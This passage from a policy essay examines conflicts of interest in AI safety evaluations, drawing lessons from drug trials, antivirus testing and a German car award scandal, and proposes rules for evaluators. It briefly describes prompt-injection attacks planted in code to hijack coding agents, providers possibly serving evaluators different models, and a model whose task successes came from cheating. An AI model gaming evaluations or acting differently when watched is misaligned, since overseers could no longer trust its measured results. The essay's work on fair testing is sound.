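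Heres and colleagues found several design choices that could have helped the sponsor:

- **Dose:** Research in the 1990s suggested that the best daily dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg, with more side effects above that. Some trials paid for by its maker used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors consistently used higher doses and sometimes allowed 12 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.
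- **Patients:** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it. Reports seldom made clear whether the trial had excluded patients whom it had already failed to help.
- **Statistics:** Some trials aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was not much worse. One standard accepted just over 60% of the competitor's effect, so if the competitor's drug cut a symptom score by 20 points, a cut of about 12.5 could count as equivalent.
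- **Reporting:** Reports often described favorable results in detail and unfavorable ones briefly or not at all. Conference posters about the same trial sometimes had different first authors, which made one trial look like several.

These choices have close equivalents in AI testing. Running a competitor's model with reasoning turned off is like giving a competitor's drug at the wrong dose, and choosing prompts that one model has already failed is like enrolling patients who have already not responded to one of the drugs. But Heres and colleagues concede they have no proof that the choices in the drug trials caused the results.

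Later research points to another cause. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded but in only one of three others, according to ScienceBlog. With so few other trials, that gap would arise by chance about one time in eight, but the wider data showed the same pattern. Oostrom estimated that removing the sponsorship effect would cut a sponsored drug's advantage by about half, according to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*.

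Adjusting for dose, trial length and patients' characteristics barely changed Oostrom's estimate. That counts against dose as the main explanation, although these adjustments can miss subtler choices, such as how quickly doctors raise the dose. Selective publication mattered much more. Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they start may help, because outsiders can then see which results were never published.

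The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers on drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favorable results on whether the product worked. If half of the other studies had favorable results, for example, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

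Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). An AI evaluation could similarly pass a checklist of good methods and still favor its sponsor through the choice of competitor, settings or results to publish.

Sponsorship doesn't always have a measurable effect. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results in trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth removal, though many of the trials did not report who had sponsored them. Tooth removal is a widely accepted way to test painkillers, and using a standard procedure may leave sponsors fewer choices about how to run a trial. If so, AI evaluators could reduce the effect of their conflicts by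 agreeing on common tests, though AI labs might then train their models for those tests.

### Antivirus tests and the companies behind them

Security software is the closest parallel to AI models, because testers of both attack a product that its maker keeps updating. Security testing labs often charge vendors to take part in the tests that rank them, and many accept the software directly from those vendors.

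In 2015, three testers, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew their awards to the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Qihoo had submitted versions that used a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, by default. The tests measured those versions accurately, but most customers used versions in which that engine was turned off and Qihoo's own was on.

Meta did something similar in April 2025, when it gave the Chatbot Arena leaderboard a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for conversation. That version ranked near the top, but the public version ranked far lower when it was added. Meta had labeled its entry experimental, but the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

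The security industry has tried to set common rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which vendors and testers founded in 2008. In 2018 AMTSO adopted a protocol under which testers should notify vendors, publish a plan in advance, disclose conflicts and let vendors comment on the results. AMTSO checks whether a test followed the protocol but doesn't vouch for the scores.

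Advance notice lets a vendor correct an unfair setup but also gives the vendor time to prepare its product for the test. NSS Labs, an American testing company, objected that vendors had too much power in AMTSO. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow the protocol. NSS dropped what remained of the case in late 2019, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. The same concern about vendors' power would apply to a testing body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded together.

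CrowdStrike and NSS were already in a dispute over one test. CrowdStrike had paid NSS for private testing, was unhappy with the work, and declined to take part in a public comparison. NSS got the software through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike cut off NSS's access, argued that NSS had broken the software's license terms, and in February 2017 asked a court to block publication. The judge refused, and NSS published a poor rating based partly on incomplete results.

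When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS said that the results were inaccurate and that it had not properly configured the product to block attacks. That would be a serious error, but the settlement terms were confidential, so readers can't tell how much of the decision to retract was due to the evidence rather than the cost of the lawsuit. The case also shows how easily a vendor can interrupt a test of software that depends on its servers, as an AI provider could do to anyone who tests a model through its API.

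### Licenses that forbid benchmarks

Database companies have used license terms to keep bad test results from being published. In 1983, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, reportedly complained to DeWitt's department. Oracle then added a license term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Other vendors copied the term, now known as a DeWitt clause.

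A vendor that can forbid the publication of test results can allow favorable ones and block the rest. Such bans have already affected AI testing. For example, Iterate.ai's researchers could not name the company that hosted one of their models.

Courts have given testers only limited help. In 2003, a New York court stopped the antivirus maker Network Associates from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive but did not decide whether a clearly worded ban would be lawful.

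Competition has sometimes worked better at opening products to testing. In 2021, the data company Databricks dropped its ban on benchmarking and required any competitor that benchmarks its products to let Databricks benchmark theirs. AI labs could adopt a similar term, although it would protect only rivals, not universities or customers.

### A rigged car award in Germany

The German motoring club ADAC had about 19 million members and a reputation for trustworthy tests. In January 2014, the Süddeutsche Zeitung accused it of inflating the vote for Germany's favorite car. The club had reported 34,299 votes for the winner, the Volkswagen Golf, but the real number was 3,409.

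ADAC first denied the report. Its communications chief, Michael Ramstetter, then admitted changing the figures and resigned. Deloitte, the accounting firm the club hired to investigate, found that the order of the leading cars had also been changed. Carmakers returned their trophies, and ADAC's president resigned in February. The club later separated its commercial businesses and a charitable foundation from the membership association.

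No carmaker is known to have paid for the false figures, which benefited the club and its magazine by making the award look more important. ADAC had this motive even though its members funded it, and an AI evaluator that takes no money from labs could also want its ranking to look bigger or more decisive than it is. An outside count of the original votes would have exposed the fraud immediately. An auditor could protect an AI ranking in the same way by recalculating its scores from the saved answers.

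### Testing a product that can change overnight

A tester who buys a car keeps it, and anyone who doubts the result can usually buy another of the same model. Downloadable AI models offer similar assurance because two testers can confirm that they have identical files, but a provider can change or retire a model that runs on its own servers at any time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March but only 5% in June, so a safety score from March would have been badly out of date by then.

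Different customers can also get different versions of the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. Some differences may have come from innocent changes that made the models cheaper to run. A provider could also recognize an evaluator's account and serve it a more cautious model, though there is no evidence that any major lab has done so.

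Secret shopping can partly guard against a provider treating an evaluator's account differently. The evaluator could send the same prompts from its own account and from ordinary customer accounts, then compare the results. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the evaluator's account and 4% of the time on the others, the evaluator would need about 1,140 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using undercover accounts could be a breach of contract if the provider's terms restrict testing.

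The table shows how well the other industries' practices would transfer to AI.

| Practice | Use for AI models |
|---|---|
| Buying samples anonymously | Works for released models, but not for unreleased ones that only the provider can supply |
| Repeat checks after certification, as at UL | More necessary than for most products, because a hosted model can change without notice |
| Funding from insurers or buyers | Works best for common, measurable losses |
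| Registering tests in advance | Works well, if the plan names the model version and settings but keeps the prompts secret |
| Comparing the tested version with the one on sale | Easy for downloadable models; needs statistical tests or the provider's records for hosted ones |
| Recalculating scores from raw records | Works well, if the tester saves every answer with its date, version and settings |

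Unannounced inspections are the hardest practice to copy in AI evaluation. UL's inspectors can take a product off the production line, but an outside evaluator can't see which model a provider's servers are running unless the provider gives it access.

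## Rules that would make these results trustworthy

Evaluators usually can't inspect a provider's servers, so rules for AI safety results have to focus mainly on the evaluator's ties to AI labs and the design of the test, which outsiders can check.

The rules should be strictest for reassuring results that others can't check, and lightest for faults that others can reproduce. Others can confirm a working attack on a released model by repeating it, so it matters little who found it. A finding that a model resisted attack depends on how hard the tester tried, and if the model is unreleased, few others can repeat the test.

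### A rule for each tie

A rule can exclude an evaluator altogether, remove a conflicted person or company from one decision (recusal), or separate the evaluation staff and their budget from the rest of the business. It can also require disclosure or require someone else to repeat the work. Disclosure should apply to every tie, and the table gives the main additional rule for each.

| Tie | Main rule | Cost | What it leaves open |
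|---|---|---|---|
| Building on or hosting the model | Replication: another evaluator reruns a sample before the company publishes a ranking | Some days of outside work and a delay | The company can avoid testing its supplier at all |
| Selling protection or rankings | Separation: people who score models don't sell to labs or earn bonuses from sales | Extra staff | Alarming results still help the whole company |
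| Competing | Recusal: a rival may supply attacks, but somebody else runs and grades them | An outside operator's fee | The rival still chooses which faults to look for |
| Sharing owners or funders | Exclusion above a set stake | Evaluators lose some investors and donors | Hopes of a future sale or gift |
| Being paid as a partner | Exclusion of firms that sell the provider other services or help sell its models | The provider loses some of the largest firms | The provider still controls access |

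Replication is a better safeguard than exclusion for companies that build on models, because these companies use the models all day and see failures that no benchmark covers. But replication can correct only published scores. A company that fears its supplier can still withhold a bad result, unless it has announced the test in advance.

Separation is a weak rule because the separated staff still work for the same company. It makes sense for security companies mainly because excluding them would remove many of the best attackers. A company that sells protection should also keep its own products out of its rankings. Gray Swan's tracker includes what appears to be its own hardened version of an Nvidia model. Under this rule, Gray Swan would publish that result on a separate page, after an outside evaluator had checked it.

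If rivals had to recuse themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have run and graded their own tests of each other's models, as they did in 2025. Each would have given its prompts to an outside evaluator, who would have run them on both companies' models.

The last two rules would be the most disruptive. If Anthropic still owns a large enough share of Goodfire, Goodfire could help OpenAI debug its models but could not publish evaluations of them. Accenture would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic's models and selling services based on them. If Accenture chose to keep selling those services, Anthropic would lose its first embedded evaluator.

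### Shares, fees and recent jobs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with nearly 50 authors, has the most detailed rules for the people who conduct audits. Several of its authors work for organizations that could conduct them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they are partly proposing rules for their own field.

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, but other team members could if they disclosed them. The paper allows this because many experts on advanced AI hold such shares, and former employees of a private company often can't sell theirs quickly. It leaves open how to treat indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a lab's parent company.

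Audit firms would also avoid depending on any single client for much of their revenue. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Those limits would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor whose only income came from six clients paying equal fees would get 16.7% from each, and it would need ten such clients to bring each one's share down to 10%. The paper therefore suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of clients.

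A limit on the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one client should count donations as well as fees. In 2025, donations from Anthropic employees made up about twice the share of Transluce's revenue that other fields allow from one client, though perhaps no single donor gave much.

The proposal includes cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and audit firms in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent lab employee could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such tie. A firm could abuse this by appointing a lead auditor who only signs the work of a conflicted subcontractor. The paper acknowledges that risk and cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings.

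The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, which show how much an audit relied on the company's word. It describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it for advanced AI generally. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader review of the company, and the paper recommends that the leading developers reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

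These levels would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a deep one. But they don't measure impartiality. A business partner of the lab could carry out a level 2 audit, and readers would still have reason to doubt its conclusions.

The paper covers audits that use non-public information. It excludes tests that outsiders run without such access, including tests by customers deciding whether to adopt a product, so it doesn't cover most of the public rankings by downstream companies. Its rules on shares and revenue would apply to those rankings with fairly little change, but someone would have to adopt them.

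### A common fund for evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their AI capital spending into a common fund. At the spending levels of the time, each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. A company that spends $200 billion would owe $100 million.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the evaluators. It would rotate evaluators after a set period with one company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

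Under this formula, a lab that rents its computing power would pay little if it has little capital spending of its own, while the cloud company that serves it could pay a lot. A levy on the computing power used to train models would spread the cost more evenly.

A voluntary fund also gives its contributors some leverage. If five companies contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the budget falls by 20%. This leverage is much weaker than a client's power to cancel an evaluator's whole contract, and a levy set by law would remove it. But a fund would still leave labs in control of access, and the Gujarat experiment doesn't show that central payment works without random assignment and back-checks.

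*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers in high-risk sectors. It doesn't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic said in September that no pooled fund existed.

### Licences for verifiers

Another proposal is for governments to license private bodies to examine developers and certify that they meet set standards. The government could withdraw a body's license for poor work. As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have had the attorney general designate such bodies and would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. It did not become law that year.

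A licence gives a verifier something to lose besides a client. Suppose that a verifier has n clients who pay equal fees, that an honest report would lose it one client, and that a dishonest one would cost it the licence with probability q. Honesty then pays when

q > 1/n

To deter dishonest reports, the chance of losing the licence must be above about 17% for a verifier with six clients, but 2% is enough for one with 50. Licensing should therefore work better for verifiers that examine hundreds of ordinary AI products than for those that examine only a few leading labs. In either case, the regulator needs back-checks to catch dishonest reports.

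The legal defense in the California bill would have made a certificate more valuable, so labs would have been more tempted to look for a lenient verifier. Assigning verifiers at random would deal with this if there were enough qualified ones.

Licences could also help buyers identify competent evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell from outside whether a firm can do the work. Brown would build an accreditation system before anything else. An established firm would probably benefit from one, since accreditation makes it harder for new firms to compete, but the problem Brown describes is real. Fathom also finds that the field has no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest, and a licensing body would have to write one.

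### How to run the test

Rules about the test itself can limit the damage that a conflicted evaluator does, and they apply to a small start-up as easily as to a licensed auditor. Rules about an evaluator's ties to AI labs can't fix an unfair comparison.

The evaluator should first publish a plan that names the questions, the models, the scoring and what would count as a failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of registration because it prevents evaluators from choosing their criteria after seeing the results. Evaluators should still be free to follow up surprises with more tests if they label those tests as unplanned.

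For a released model, the evaluator should test through ordinary paid accounts and compare the results with those from any special access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial model's guardrails can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits can keep a sample too small to be reliable. Special access can avoid both problems, but an evaluator whom the provider recognizes can't fairly test how well the provider detects misuse by ordinary customers.

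Some providers' terms forbid such testing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a safe harbor for testers who follow established practices. It also recommends that companies promise not to read, keep or train on an evaluator's prompts without permission.

Equal effort is hard to define. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that comparisons keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. It cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated hacking tasks by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the largest budget.

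OpenAI's playbook also suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as an example of a common harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Codex is a reasonable candidate because anyone can inspect it. But OpenAI develops Codex and its models together, so a comparison using only Codex might favor OpenAI. Running every model in two harnesses from different companies would show whether it does.

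The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the EU, sets different rules for scoring and prompting in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. Evaluators should always score models by the same criteria and with the same graders. They may prompt models differently if they want to see the best that each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may fail on another. This is sensible, but it gives a conflicted evaluator a way to favor one model. Spending the same number of hours on each model's prompts and recording every change would make that harder.

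The guide also tells evaluators to check their graders for bias and to compare a sample of automatic scores with human judgments. Using several judge models can also reduce grading errors. If three judges each misgrade 5% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misgrades about 0.7%. Judge models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller.

The evaluator should release its records of each attempt, with dangerous details removed. Reviewing such records can change a result substantially, as an example in OpenAI's playbook shows. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and disqualifying those cut the estimate to about six hours.

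A second evaluator with different ties to the lab should check a random sample of the records and rerun some of the attempts. The ties should differ because two resellers of the same model, for example, would share the same incentive. If the first evaluator wrongly graded 5% of the answers in its own favor, a checker who regrades 60 random answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. One disputed grade proves little, but several in the same direction would justify a full review.

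### A right of reply without a veto

Providers should be able to correct errors before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting them correct facts, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. Their objections would go on record so that readers could see how the auditors responded. Arbitrators could settle disputes without delaying the whole audit.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidance for outside assessors gives the developer more rights, including time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions. According to Constantin, it also bases much of the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a company has adequately managed the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception.

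OpenAI invites assessors to look for risks that it missed. But the company decides which claims go into a safety case, so an assessor who examines only those claims could miss the largest problem. A fair rule would let assessors add their own subjects. It would give the provider perhaps ten working days to correct factual errors, or longer if the report describes flaws that attackers could exploit, and then let the assessor publish even if the provider disagrees.

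Good testing guides don't settle who should do the testing. OpenAI's playbook covers neither payment nor conflicts of interest. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no section on independence. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of how models tend to behave, which make up much of the safety rankings that companies publish.

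### What the rules require at the end of 2026

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX should each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

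The deadlines don't include a test of the auditor's independence or a date by which the auditor must finish. A company could apparently meet the first deadline by hiring a consultancy that also sells the company's models. OpenAI has already presented its pilot with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. If the pilot does meet them, the accord allows assessments from which the company can redact evidence.

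Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the accord legally binding. A binding version would need to define who counts as an external auditor, and could borrow the limits on shares, revenue and other services from existing proposals.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must get independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, many developers had signed but Meta had not.

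The exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator makes sense in such a small field, but a company could set its requirements so narrowly that nobody qualifies. The Code also promises evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from sending the model questions and reading its answers to examining and modifying its internal workings. The Code appears to require independence only from the signatory, so a tie to the signatory's rival might not disqualify an evaluator.

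US state laws rely mostly on disclosure. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required yearly independent audits. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for those third parties' independence. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, focuses on developers' own safety plans and incident reports.

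| Rule | Legal force | Test of an evaluator's independence | Covers downstream companies' voluntary reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | None in the published deadlines | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with binding law | Appears to concern ties to the signatory | No |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | None | No |

All three are aimed at developers, so none of them applies when a software company ranks the labs that supply it. The main legal limit on such a ranking is the ordinary law on advertising and deception. Microsoft is not one of the accord's six signatories, and the accord would not cover its leaderboard even if the company had signed.

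### A coding company ranks its supplier first

Fernhill is an invented company whose coding agent runs mostly on provider A's model. It publishes a report that calls A's model the safest for coding. For each model tested, Fernhill planted malicious text in software projects 200 times to try to hijack an agent that read it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against A's model, 5% against B's and 12% against C's.

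The report leaves out that A gives Fernhill a 25% discount and early access to new models. Fernhill spent a year adjusting its agent's instructions to A's model and then used the same instructions for B's and C's. A's model graded the results. Fernhill also tested whether the models leak passwords, and dropped that test when A's model came last.

Even a reader who knew none of this should doubt the headline, because chance could explain A's lead. If the attempts are independent, the 95% range for the gap between A and B is about −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points. For now, Fernhill can fairly claim only that, in its own product, 2% of its hijacking attempts against A's model succeeded, and it should mention the discount in the same sentence.

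Fernhill then starts again under the rules and publishes a plan that includes both tests. It leaves its own agent out, runs the models in two open-source harnesses and spends a day on the instructions for each model. It makes 600 different attempts per model in each test, split evenly between the harnesses. Three judge models from different companies grade the results with the tested models' names hidden, and the three providers get ten working days to comment. A company that builds mostly on B's model reruns a fifth of the attempts through ordinary accounts and gets similar rates.

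| Attacks that succeeded | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, first report | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Hijacking, second report | 4% | 4.5% | 11% |
| Password leaks, second report | 9% | 3% | 4% |

On hijacking, the gap between A and B is now half a point, with a range of about −1.8 to 2.8, and both did clearly better than C. On passwords, A did clearly worse than B or C, and the range for its gap with C is about 2 to 8 points.

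Fernhill may now claim that A's and B's models resisted these hijacking attempts about equally well, that both did better than C's, and that A's leaked passwords most often. It can't call A's model the safest. It could reasonably recommend B's model to a customer who worries about both hijacking and password leaks, though B competes with Fernhill's supplier. The published plan makes it hard for Fernhill to drop the password test again, but nothing would have forced it to publish the plan.

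### Experts, real faults and small budgets

Some critics will object that strict rules would exclude the few people who can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people at specialized nonprofits and public institutes evaluate advanced AI full time. In Fathom's article, Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs an evaluation start-up, says "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" until the field is better developed.

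A total ban on evaluators with conflicts of interest is hardest to justify for unreleased models and specialized dangers such as biological weapons, where it could leave nobody competent to do the work. In those cases, a conflicted expert could explain the system or design a test attack while somebody else grades the results and writes the conclusion. A ban is easier to justify for public rankings of released models, because many more people can run those tests. A shortage of experts doesn't justify hiding a conflict, so anyone who makes an exception to the ban should publish the reason for it.

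Companies with a stake in the outcome find real faults, and a rule that silenced them would make everyone less safe. These rules would let a security company or a rival lab publish any fault, provided that it discloses its ties and gives enough detail for others to reproduce the problem. Claims that compare models would have to meet stricter requirements. A lab that reports 50 genuine faults in a rival's model hasn't shown that its own model has fewer unless it searched both models equally hard.

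The cost for small companies depends on what they want to claim. Fernhill's second report needed 3,600 attempts, plus 720 for the back-check. At 50 cents each, these attempts would cost $2,160. Four days of an outside reviewer's time at $1,500 a day would bring the total to $8,160, not counting Fernhill's own staff time. A small company could afford that for a report it expects will bring in customers. Tests of agents that work for hours would cost far more, but a company that couldn't pay for a fair comparison could still report individual faults.

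Small companies could also check one another's work without charge. Because mutual testing encourages leniency, three or more could form a ring in which no company checks the one that checks it. With three companies, the first would check the second, the second the third, and the third the first.
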